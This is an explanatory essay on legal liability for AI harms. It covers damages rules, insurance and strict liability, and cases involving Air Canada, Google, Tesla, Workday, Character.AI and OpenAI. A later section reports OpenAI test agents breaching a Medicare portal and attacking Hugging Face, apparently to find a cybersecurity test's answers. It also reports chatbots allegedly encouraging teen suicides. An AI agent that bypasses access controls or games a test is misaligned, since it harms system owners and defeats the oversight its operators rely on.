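How liability is divided matters most to a victim when one of the companies has no money. Suppose the man with the heart monitor has lost €300,000, and a court finds the manufacturer 60% responsible and the software company 40%. Under the EU directive, both can be jointly and severally liable, so he can collect the whole sum from either of them. Whichever company pays can then try to recover the other's share. If the software company is bankrupt, the manufacturer bears the full €300,000, whereas if each company owed only its own share, he would receive €180,000 from the manufacturer and nothing from the software company.

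Joint liability moves the risk that one liable company goes bankrupt from the victim to the other liable companies. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to reclaim money from a small software company whose component was defective. This protects start-ups without reducing what the victim receives.

A victim is in a much worse position if every liable company is bankrupt. Member states may use or create compensation schemes for such victims, preferably without public money, but the directive does not require them to. It also does not require manufacturers to carry insurance.

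Bankruptcy is a serious risk with AI because a small company can supply a program to very many people. If a start-up with €1 million in assets injures 100 people who each lose €100,000, it owes €10 million but can pay only a tenth of that. Liability also gives the company only a weak incentive to be careful, since it can lose at most €1 million whether it injures ten people or a thousand.

Compulsory insurance would address both problems. Victims could collect from the insurer, which would have reason to ask how the company tests its program and to charge careless companies more. With a million users, the €10 million would come to €10 each. Britain already has a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim, who does not have to find out what went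 wrong in the software. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

AI systems may be harder to insure than cars. Most car accidents happen independently of one another, but one faulty update can injure many customers at once. Insurers might respond with high premiums, caps or exclusions, and if nobody sold affordable cover, a duty to insure would effectively ban these systems. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that insurers in clinical negligence need to consider how their policies expressly deal with AI.

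Hilbert points to shared funds as another option. Nuclear operators pay into a common insurance pool, and a tax on every dose of vaccine finances compensation for people whom vaccines may have injured. Roughly 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come through settlements, without the government finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund for AI could pay the man with the stroke even if every company involved had failed. But it would also weaken the link between how careless a company is and how much it pays, unless companies with bad records paid more. Someone would also have to define the injuries the fund covers, which is easier for strokes than for refused loans.

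### The arguments over strict liability

A victim who has to prove negligence needs to know what the company should have done differently, which may be impossible to discover inside a model with billions of parameters. The company has the test results and can change the product. Strict liability gives the company a reason to look for errors that a reasonable company would have missed, and to ask whether it should sell the system at all. It also makes the people who profit from a system pay for the harm it does, and it can apply in the situation that worried Matthias, where no one deserves blame.

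Opponents can reply that strict liability discourages the use of machines that are safer than people. In the hospital example, suppose compensation is €200,000 for each missed cancer. If the software's maker had to pay for all 20 cancers missed in every 1,000 patients with cancer, it would owe €4 million and would raise its price to match. A hospital that kept its radiologists would pay nothing for the 30 cancers they missed, provided they had been careful. If it kept them because they were cheaper, ten more patients would have their cancers missed.

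The EU directive does not make the maker pay for every error, as that objection assumes. The maker is liable only if the software is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a program that misses fewer cancers than good doctors may well not be defective. In that case, the maker probably avoids most of the €4 million, but most of the 20 patients get nothing. The directive mainly helps people injured by defective products and does much less for those harmed by the errors that good products still make.

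Lawmakers could compensate every patient whose cancer was missed, whether by a person or a machine. This would remove the bias against software, but it would cost much more and would no longer be a rule about AI.

Another objection is that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every use others will make of it, and could end up insuring against all of them. The directive partly addresses this by holding a component maker liable only if the component itself was defective, not if the fault lay in the finished product's design. That distinction may be hard to make when the component is a language model that behaves differently in every application.

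Strict liability also reduces the need for courts to establish what a company knew. That may suit the man with the stroke, who needs the money, but other people may still be wearing the same monitor and might benefit from that finding. Hilbert considers lawsuits too slow to protect them and proposes a specialised regulator that could require some high-risk systems to be approved before sale.

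## Court judgments and lawsuits over harm from AI

Some lawsuits move faster than Hilbert fears. A Canadian airline passenger won compensation about 15 months after first asking for a refund. But the relatives of a woman who died in a Florida car crash in 2019 waited more than six years for a verdict, and the carmaker is still appealing.

### Wrong advice from an airline's chatbot

Air Canada sells reduced fares to passengers whose close relatives have died. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt consulted the chatbot on the airline's website about these fares. The chatbot gave the wrong rule, that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction that month. The airline refused because it does not accept applications made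 after travel. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is now probably the best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistakes. The tribunal decides small claims, and Moffatt had no lawyer. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The notorious separate-entity argument is therefore his paraphrase of one unexplained sentence, and the airline may never have thought it through. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected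 it because the chatbot is just a part of Air Canada's website.

The rest of the decision applied ordinary negligence law. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of its site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one page against another. The airline did not tell him how the chatbot worked, but Moffatt's screenshot of the answer was enough evidence to decide the claim.

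Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss because the airline had given advice to its own customer, who relied on it. The loan applicant has a weaker claim because she did not act on anything the bank told her.

### False accusations in Google's search summaries

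Some of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that answer searches, falsely linked two publishers from the same Munich media group to scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, writes that one overview said one of them ran subscription frauds and operated under changing names. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating the claims.

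For two decades German courts had treated search engines as only indirectly involved in what they display. A search company was liable only if it failed to act after being notified of an obvious violation, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. The Munich judges instead treated the overviews as Google's own content, so Google was liable even without prior notice. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the judges also rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the results. Air Canada had made a similar argument about its other web page, which failed for a similar reason.

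Google maintains that its overviews reflect information already on the web. That is a fair description of a list of links, where the reader can see who is making an accusation, but it is less convincing for a summary, which can combine several pages into a claim that none of them made.

According to Security Management, the court also held that freedom of speech does not protect the overviews, because an algorithm produced them. Google said it would appeal.

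Five weeks after the hearing, the publishers got an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but no money. Such an order is quicker to obtain than compensation because the claimant does not have to prove how much business it lost because of the falsehood. But it does nothing about readers who already believe the accusation.

### Sharing the blame for a Tesla crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

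Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla, which blamed McGee. Tesla's advertising had told the public that its car drove itself, which made it harder to argue that the driver was in control. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's opinion sending the case to trial mentions a 2016 video, which states that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

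On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Tesla does not have to cover McGee's share of roughly $86 million, though it might have to under the EU directive's joint liability rules. According to the law firm WSHB, this was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death directly tied to the operation of Autopilot.

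The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury considered the driver primarily responsible. This argument is not strong on its own, because punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, not on its share of the fault. Whether Tesla behaved badly enough to deserve them can reasonably be disputed, and they make up more than four-fifths of the money awarded. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), an American business lobby, objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal is still pending.

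The verdict contrasts with the outcome after the death in Tempe, where Uber settled privately and only its safety driver was convicted. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty, but a civil jury can divide fault by percentages, so it can blame a careless driver and still hold her employer or the carmaker responsible.

### Job applicants and the company that screens them

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) discusses the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, who applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes and, he says, often before anyone had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

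American discrimination law applies mainly to employers, so Mobley had to show that it also covers a software supplier. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) describes his two arguments. The court rejected the first, that Workday is an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. It accepted as plausible the second, that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because they may have delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. An agent here means someone who acts on another's behalf, in this case the company Workday rather than its software.

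The reasoning resembles the SCHUFA judgment, in which the supplier of a score could not avoid responsibility by pointing to the lender that used it. It also solves a practical problem of proof. Each employer rejected Mobley once, which proves almost nothing on its own, and only the supplier has the records that could show a pattern across a hundred employers.

On 16 May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join his age claim, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The claim rests on "disparate impact", meaning that a practice hurts one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law does not give job applicants this protection, and cited two federal appeals courts that agree, HR Dive reports. The case continued, and in June the court allowed disability claims alleging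 that the software may penalise signs of illness such as gaps in employment, according to FMG Law.

After almost four years, nobody has established whether Workday's software discriminates. The judge has only decided which accusations would be unlawful if true. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* notes that a presidential order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to end their own inquiries into disparate impact, which has made private lawsuits like this one more important.

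A victory for Mobley would do little for the loan applicant, because an error like the one in her score counts as discrimination only if it harms a legally protected group more than others.

### Whether a chatbot app is a product

Character.AI is an app where people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became deeply attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google, the founders' former employer, to which they later returned.

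The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. On 21 May 2025 she let most of it continue. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the most detailed ruling so far on this kind of harm, and it dealt with four main defences:

- **Free speech.** The company argued that its users have a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge agreed that it could rely on its users' rights, but was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the output is speech. In her view, the defendants had not explained why words "strung together" by a language model should count.
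- **No product.** They said the app was a service, so that strict product liability could not apply. She held that it is a product as far as the claims concern its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not as far as they concern ideas or expressions.
- **No duty of care.** She held that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control.
- **Google's distance.** Google said it had only invested in the company and sold it services. But Garcia alleged that its technology was built into the app and that its own staff had studied the dangers, and this was enough to keep Google in the case.

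The judge dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted distress on Garcia, partly because their conduct was aimed at her son and not at her.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks the ruling is badly wrong. He argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. He also thinks the distinction between design and content is illusory, because nobody can describe what is wrong with the app without describing what it does.

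His first point is hard to answer, but his second is persuasive for only some of the alleged defects. A character that stammers and insists it is human is expressing something, so a claim about that trait is hard to separate from a claim about its words. A claim about a missing button for reporting harmful messages is easier to separate, since adding the button would not change what the characters write.

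Goldman also notes that, by arguing from its users' rights, the company did not have to say whether it was publishing the chatbot's words itself, so it could still deny being the publisher if sued for defamation. The Munich judgment shows why that might matter. A company that claims the output as its own speech may gain constitutional protection in America, but it also becomes the author of every false statement in that output.

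No higher court will decide these questions in Garcia's case because Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" in January 2026 to settle several suits, including hers and others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The companies did not disclose the sums.

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also say that OpenAI had technology to block conversations and used it to protect copyright but not to stop conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

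OpenAI's main defence is that it did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. It also blames his "misuse" of the product. California's new ban on blaming an AI's autonomy does not affect this defence, because OpenAI is blaming the user.

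The parents have unusually good evidence of what ChatGPT told their son, because the chat history records all of it. But the history cannot show what he would have done without ChatGPT. A jury might accept that several things contributed, as the jury in the Tesla case did, and still find it very difficult to say how much any one of them contributed. The many messages urging him to get help could help OpenAI's defense, or they could show that OpenAI knew he was in danger and let the conversations continue.

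A California court has since consolidated 12 such cases. Five of the eight cases that the lawyers described in their request to consolidate them concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself.

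The range of harms alleged in these lawsuits is growing. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a suit by the widow of a man who died in a mass shooting at Florida State University, and another by a man who says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. These claimants did not take part in the chatbot conversations they complain about, and their claims involve another person's alleged crime, so it may be even harder to prove that OpenAI caused the harm. None of the suits against OpenAI had led to a reported verdict by November 2026.

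### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. The filing also automatically pauses most private lawsuits against Character Technologies.

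Besides facing lawsuits, Character.ai was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely because of computing and staff costs. It told the court that it hoped to resolve all the legal claims against it together, including private suits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Kentucky had sued it in January over self-harm by children. Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

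On 2 December Character.ai named the winners of an auction. A new company, Smirks and Pangs, is to buy the app for $24.7 million in cash, and Disney is to pay $20 million to license the technology, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The court will hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete both sales around the end of the month, according to its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

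The sales would raise $44.7 million in cash, while the company put its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. It also has other assets, so injured families may still get something, but they will have to share whatever is left with the other creditors.

Much of the company's value may already have gone elsewhere. Disney has hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and is expected to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the price of the licence, according to the Swedish business site Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. None of that money goes to the creditors. Forty-one states objected that the hiring had discouraged other buyers. The judge let the sale process go ahead but did not approve terms that would have released Disney and the former employees from legal liability, so victims may still be able to pursue claims against them.

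The decision to keep Google as a defendant in Garcia's case now looks more important than it did in 2025. Her family negotiated with one of the richest companies in the world as well as a start-up that was running out of money. Future plaintiffs suing over the same app will probably need a similar argument to reach a solvent company.

### Whom the companies blamed

| Case | Harm | Main defence | Result so far | Money | Time |
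|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Overpaid fares | No liability for a chatbot's information | Airline liable | C$812.02 | 15 months from refund request to order |
| Munich publishers v. Google | False accusations of fraud | Users should check the results | Injunction, which Google said it would appeal | None | 5 weeks from hearing to judgment |
| Benavides v. Tesla | One death, one severe injury | The driver was to blame | Tesla 33% at fault, appeal pending | $243 million | 6 years from crash to verdict |
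| Mobley v. Workday | More than 100 rejected job applications | The law does not cover this supplier or this claim | Most important claims continue | None | Nearly 4 years since filing |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Death of a 14-year-old | Free speech; the app is not a product | Settled | Undisclosed | 23 months from death to settlement |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Death of a 16-year-old | Misuse and earlier illness | No verdict | None | Over a year since filing |

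Only Air Canada came close to blaming the AI itself, and the tribunal dismissed the argument in a few sentences. The Florida judge remarked in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person, but Goldman points out that nobody had claimed it was. The other companies blamed somebody else, usually the user, or argued that the law did not cover them. Courts have had little difficulty finding a company to put on trial, but much more difficulty deciding how far it caused the harm.

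Causation was easy to prove in the Canadian case because the chatbot's answer and the wasted money were both documented. It is the main issue in the suicide cases, and the Character.AI settlements left it untested. Defences based on free speech or on the special position of search engines have failed so far, but only in first-instance courts. Google may do better on appeal, and a different American judge could agree with Goldman.

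Contracts did not decide any of these cases, though they might easily decide others. Benavides and Angulo had no contract with Tesla. Garcia disowned any agreement her son had made with Character.AI on the ground that he was a minor. An adult user may be in a different position, because many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Arbitration is usually confidential, so the public may never hear of these disputes.

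### Harms that never reach a judge

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025), which follows American litigation, listed only 13 product liability suits and six defamation suits against AI companies by early November 2025. Five of the product liability suits were against Character.AI and Google, over an app with millions of users. Most users presumably came to no harm, but more than five families very likely had a serious complaint.

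One reason is cost. Moffatt's claim was worth pursuing because the tribunal charged C$125, required no lawyer and decided the case on written evidence. In an ordinary court, a lawyer's bill could easily have exceeded the C$650.88 at stake. The Tesla and Character.AI cases involved deaths, and sums large enough to justify years of litigation against expensive lawyers. Losses of a few thousand dollars, such as the higher interest a wrongly refused borrower pays elsewhere, are larger than Moffatt's but may still be too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

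The existing judgments have limited reach. The British Columbia tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts even in its own province, and the Munich ruling does not bind judges in France or Canada. A settlement like Garcia's sets no precedent, and because the amount is secret, other families cannot use it to judge whether an offer is fair.

The people who sued also knew or inferred that a machine was involved. Moffatt had the screenshot, the publishers could read the overviews, and the parents found their children's conversations. Mobley inferred it from rejections that arrived within minutes. Someone refused a loan in a short letter has less evidence than any of them, and may not realise that there is anyone to sue besides the bank.

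## AI agents that act without instruction, and proposals to make AI a legal person

Most of the lawsuits so far concern what an AI system wrote or recommended. An AI agent can do harm more directly, by taking an action nobody told it to take. This is the hardest case for the principle that a person must always answer for harm, because the people behind the agent can truthfully say they neither ordered the harm nor knew about it. OpenAI was in that position twice in the summer of 2026.

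### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, while testing an unreleased model, OpenAI assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got past the restrictions on a website where researchers look up statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

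The agent retrieved public and non-public files, including aggregate health statistics, internal file names, and parts of the site's program files and settings. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or passwords. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that ministers described the impact as "relatively minor".

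The dates are in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the weakness in the portal |
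| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry |

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and it did so by emailing an address meant for public tip-offs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. At the inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI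 had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public.

OpenAI did answer for the breach, in that it explained what happened and apologised. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," Kwon told the inquiry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. But the company gave its explanation only because it chose to. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* noted.

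Nobody was charged. In November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This is a little strange, since the victim was a government agency that could have reported it.

The government announced new rules the same month and plans to put a bill to parliament in 2027. AI companies would have to report cyber incidents quickly and let the country's AI Safety Institute assess their models. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse. These rules should reduce the reliance on companies to disclose breaches voluntarily, but only for breaches the companies notice, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice this one. The rules would also do little for a victim who lost money, because penalties normally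 go to the state.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, the month after the Medicare breach, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. According to a complaint by California's attorney general, summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers. The agents accessed five customer data sets. OpenAI acknowledged that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards" and took actions at odds with the goals of their tasks.

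Hugging Face could have sued, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He later said his company did not have the time or resources for a legal fight, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources instead, according to the Romanian site Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. In September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

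Two parties that the agents had not attacked then sued OpenAI. On 29 September a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), asked a San Francisco court to bar the company from accessing other people's computers without permission. LASST's founder said he decided "somebody" should sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, and that it admitted more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators after disclosing only 27.

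OpenAI calls the LASST suit "completely without merit". In response to Bonta, it says he has singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That may be true, but it is not much of a defence, since each laboratory can take precautions against a problem they all know about.

### Why criminal law struggles

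Most serious crimes require both an act and a state of mind, such as intention or knowledge. For the Medicare breach, a prosecutor would probably consider the Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. To be guilty, a person must intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff intended the agent to look up spending figures. By the company's account, they learned of the June breach in August, and learning of it afterwards does not make them guilty.

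The agent cannot be guilty either, because it "has no legal personality, so it cannot hold intent or knowledge at all", according to Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). The prosecutor has to prove the state of mind of the person or company that deployed it. Hattie expects this to be very difficult when the agent did something its operator did not direct or foresee.

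Australian law offers one possible way round this. Under the federal Criminal Code, a court can treat a company as having intended an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated it, or if the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "the predictable result of an internal culture" would suit such a case quite well. But the Code first requires an act by the company's employee, agent or officer. "Agent" almost certainly means a person with authority to act for the company, not a program, so the prosecution might fail before the court reached the question of culture.

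The same difficulty affects LASST's suit, although it is a civil one, because it relies on California's computer crime law. That law covers people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission. According to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means suspecting the truth and avoiding confirmation of it. LASST also cites California's ban on the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The ban stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but LASST still has to prove that someone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

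Australia's government is considering an offence that would not depend on what a company knew. A company would be guilty if it was responsible for developing an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. One precedent is Australia's foreign bribery law, which since 2024 has punished companies that fail to prevent their associates from paying bribes.

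This seems the most promising of the criminal proposals, because it depends on what the company did before the incident rather than on anybody's state of mind during it. The difficulty is deciding which precautions are "reasonable". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says the company could have prevented the hacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet, but an agent whose job is to research public spending needs the internet. A more realistic precaution would be to limit it to a list of approved sites, or to stop it and alert a person when a site refuses it access. The offence as described also seems to apply only to developers, so a bank that removed the safeguards from somebody else's model and deployed it might not be covered.

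Nobody at OpenAI chose the Medicare breach, so the part of the case that is easiest to blame on people is the decision to wait a month before sending an email. Neither the old offence nor the proposed one covers that decision, but the planned duty to report would.

### Why civil liability struggles less

If Services Australia sued OpenAI for negligence, it would not have to prove intent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view is that companies are liable for an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That exception would not help OpenAI much because, as Bonta points out, the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It is hard to argue that there was a responsibility gap here, since OpenAI could foresee that a capable agent with fewer safeguards might break into something, even though no one foresaw a break-in at this portal on that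 June morning.

The practical obstacle is the size of the loss. Services Australia mainly lost staff time. Courts are as reluctant to compensate that purely financial loss as they are the loan applicant's. Hugging Face probably lost much more, but chose not to sue. LASST lost only the staff time it diverted to the incident. In California, a private party can sue over unfair competition only if it has lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an association's diverted staff time can be enough, so LASST may be allowed to continue its case. But even if it wins, it cannot get damages under that law for itself or for Hugging Face's customers.

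Bonta can ask for more, including the profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as a single violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing data about possible misbehaviour by its agents. The penalties could be far larger if the court instead counted, for example, each customer who read a misleading promise. The request for a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models is probably the more valuable part of the case.

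The law on dogs is a useful comparison because a dog can also do harm that its owner neither ordered nor wanted, and nobody proposes making the dog liable. Under the traditional common-law rule, often called the one-bite rule, the owner must pay, without proof of carelessness, if she knew or should have known that the dog was dangerous. Some places, such as California, make the owner pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before.

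The difference between these two rules would matter for AI agents. When the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, one OpenAI agent had already broken into a government portal, but OpenAI did not know this because it had not checked its records. A one-bite rule might reward owners for not checking. It would also be unclear whether a new model counts as the same dog as the one it replaced, and a company may replace its model every few months. The Californian rule avoids both problems. The comparison with dogs is weaker when one company develops an agent and another uses it, because dog law puts most of the responsibility on the owner, while an agent's developer usually understands it better than its user does.

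### The European idea of "electronic persons"

A more radical proposal is to make the machine itself legally responsible. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a special legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated autonomous ones could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. The same passage of the resolution listed more modest options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a public register with a number linking each robot to its fund.

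In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against making robots legal persons. They thought the idea overestimated what robots can do and rested on the mistaken belief that nobody could otherwise prove liability. They also argued that no existing legal status would fit. A status modelled on humans would bring rights such as dignity, which would be absurd for a robot. A status modelled on companies would require people to represent and direct the robot, so it would not remove the need for a responsible person.

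The European Commission did not take up the proposal. An expert group it appointed concluded in 2019 that AI systems do not need legal personality for liability purposes, because existing persons can and should answer for the harm. By October 2020 the European Parliament had changed its position, stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. UNESCO's member states took the same position in 2021.

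In *Of, for, and by the people*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) accept that lawmakers can give legal personality to anything, including AI, and can grant some of its rights and duties without the others. They object that people would abuse legal personality for AI. A manufacturer could put a risky robot on the market as a separate legal person and, when it hurt somebody, say that the victim must sue the robot. A robot with legal rights could also violate people's rights without having anything worth suing for.

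The collapse of the International Tin Council is a real example of this danger, although it did not involve machines. The council, which governments had set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 Britain's highest court held that the council was a legal person separate from its member states, so its creditors could not make the states pay. The states later paid part of the debt in a settlement, although they were not obliged to.

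Ordinary companies also shield their owners from liability. A shareholder in a bankrupt company loses her investment but not her house, and most countries accept this because it encourages investment. But these countries also limit the protection in ways that would be hard to apply to an AI system. Courts can sometimes make the owners pay if they abused the company's separate status, and directors who act dishonestly can go to prison. An electronic person might have no directors, and if it did, they would be the responsible people whom the new status was supposed to make unnecessary.

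### Agents that nobody owns

The case for some form of legal personality is strongest for AI systems with no identifiable owner. Suppose a man sets up an agent that buys and sells website names, keeps its earnings in digital currency and uses them to pay for its own computing. He dies without his family knowing about the agent, and it goes on trading for years. If it defrauds somebody, the victim has nobody to sue.

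In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo and colleagues argue that such an agent could be given a limited legal status that would let people sue it and courts sanction it. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations that a society can assign separately as needed, so a court would not have to decide whether the agent is conscious. This answers the open letter's objection about dignity, since an agent could be sued without having any human rights. The objection that personhood would shield people from liability remains, because making it available to ownerless agents will give people a reason to make their own agents look ownerless.

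Gervais and Nay (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and interspecific law*, also see an advantage in giving AI a legal form, because it would create a definite target for legal action. They think the law may be closer to this than most people suppose. The possibility goes back to an argument by the American law professor Shawn Bayern about limited liability companies, which are a flexible type of American business:

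1. A person sets up the company as its only member.
2. The company's operating agreement commits it to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person leaves, and the company continues with no members.

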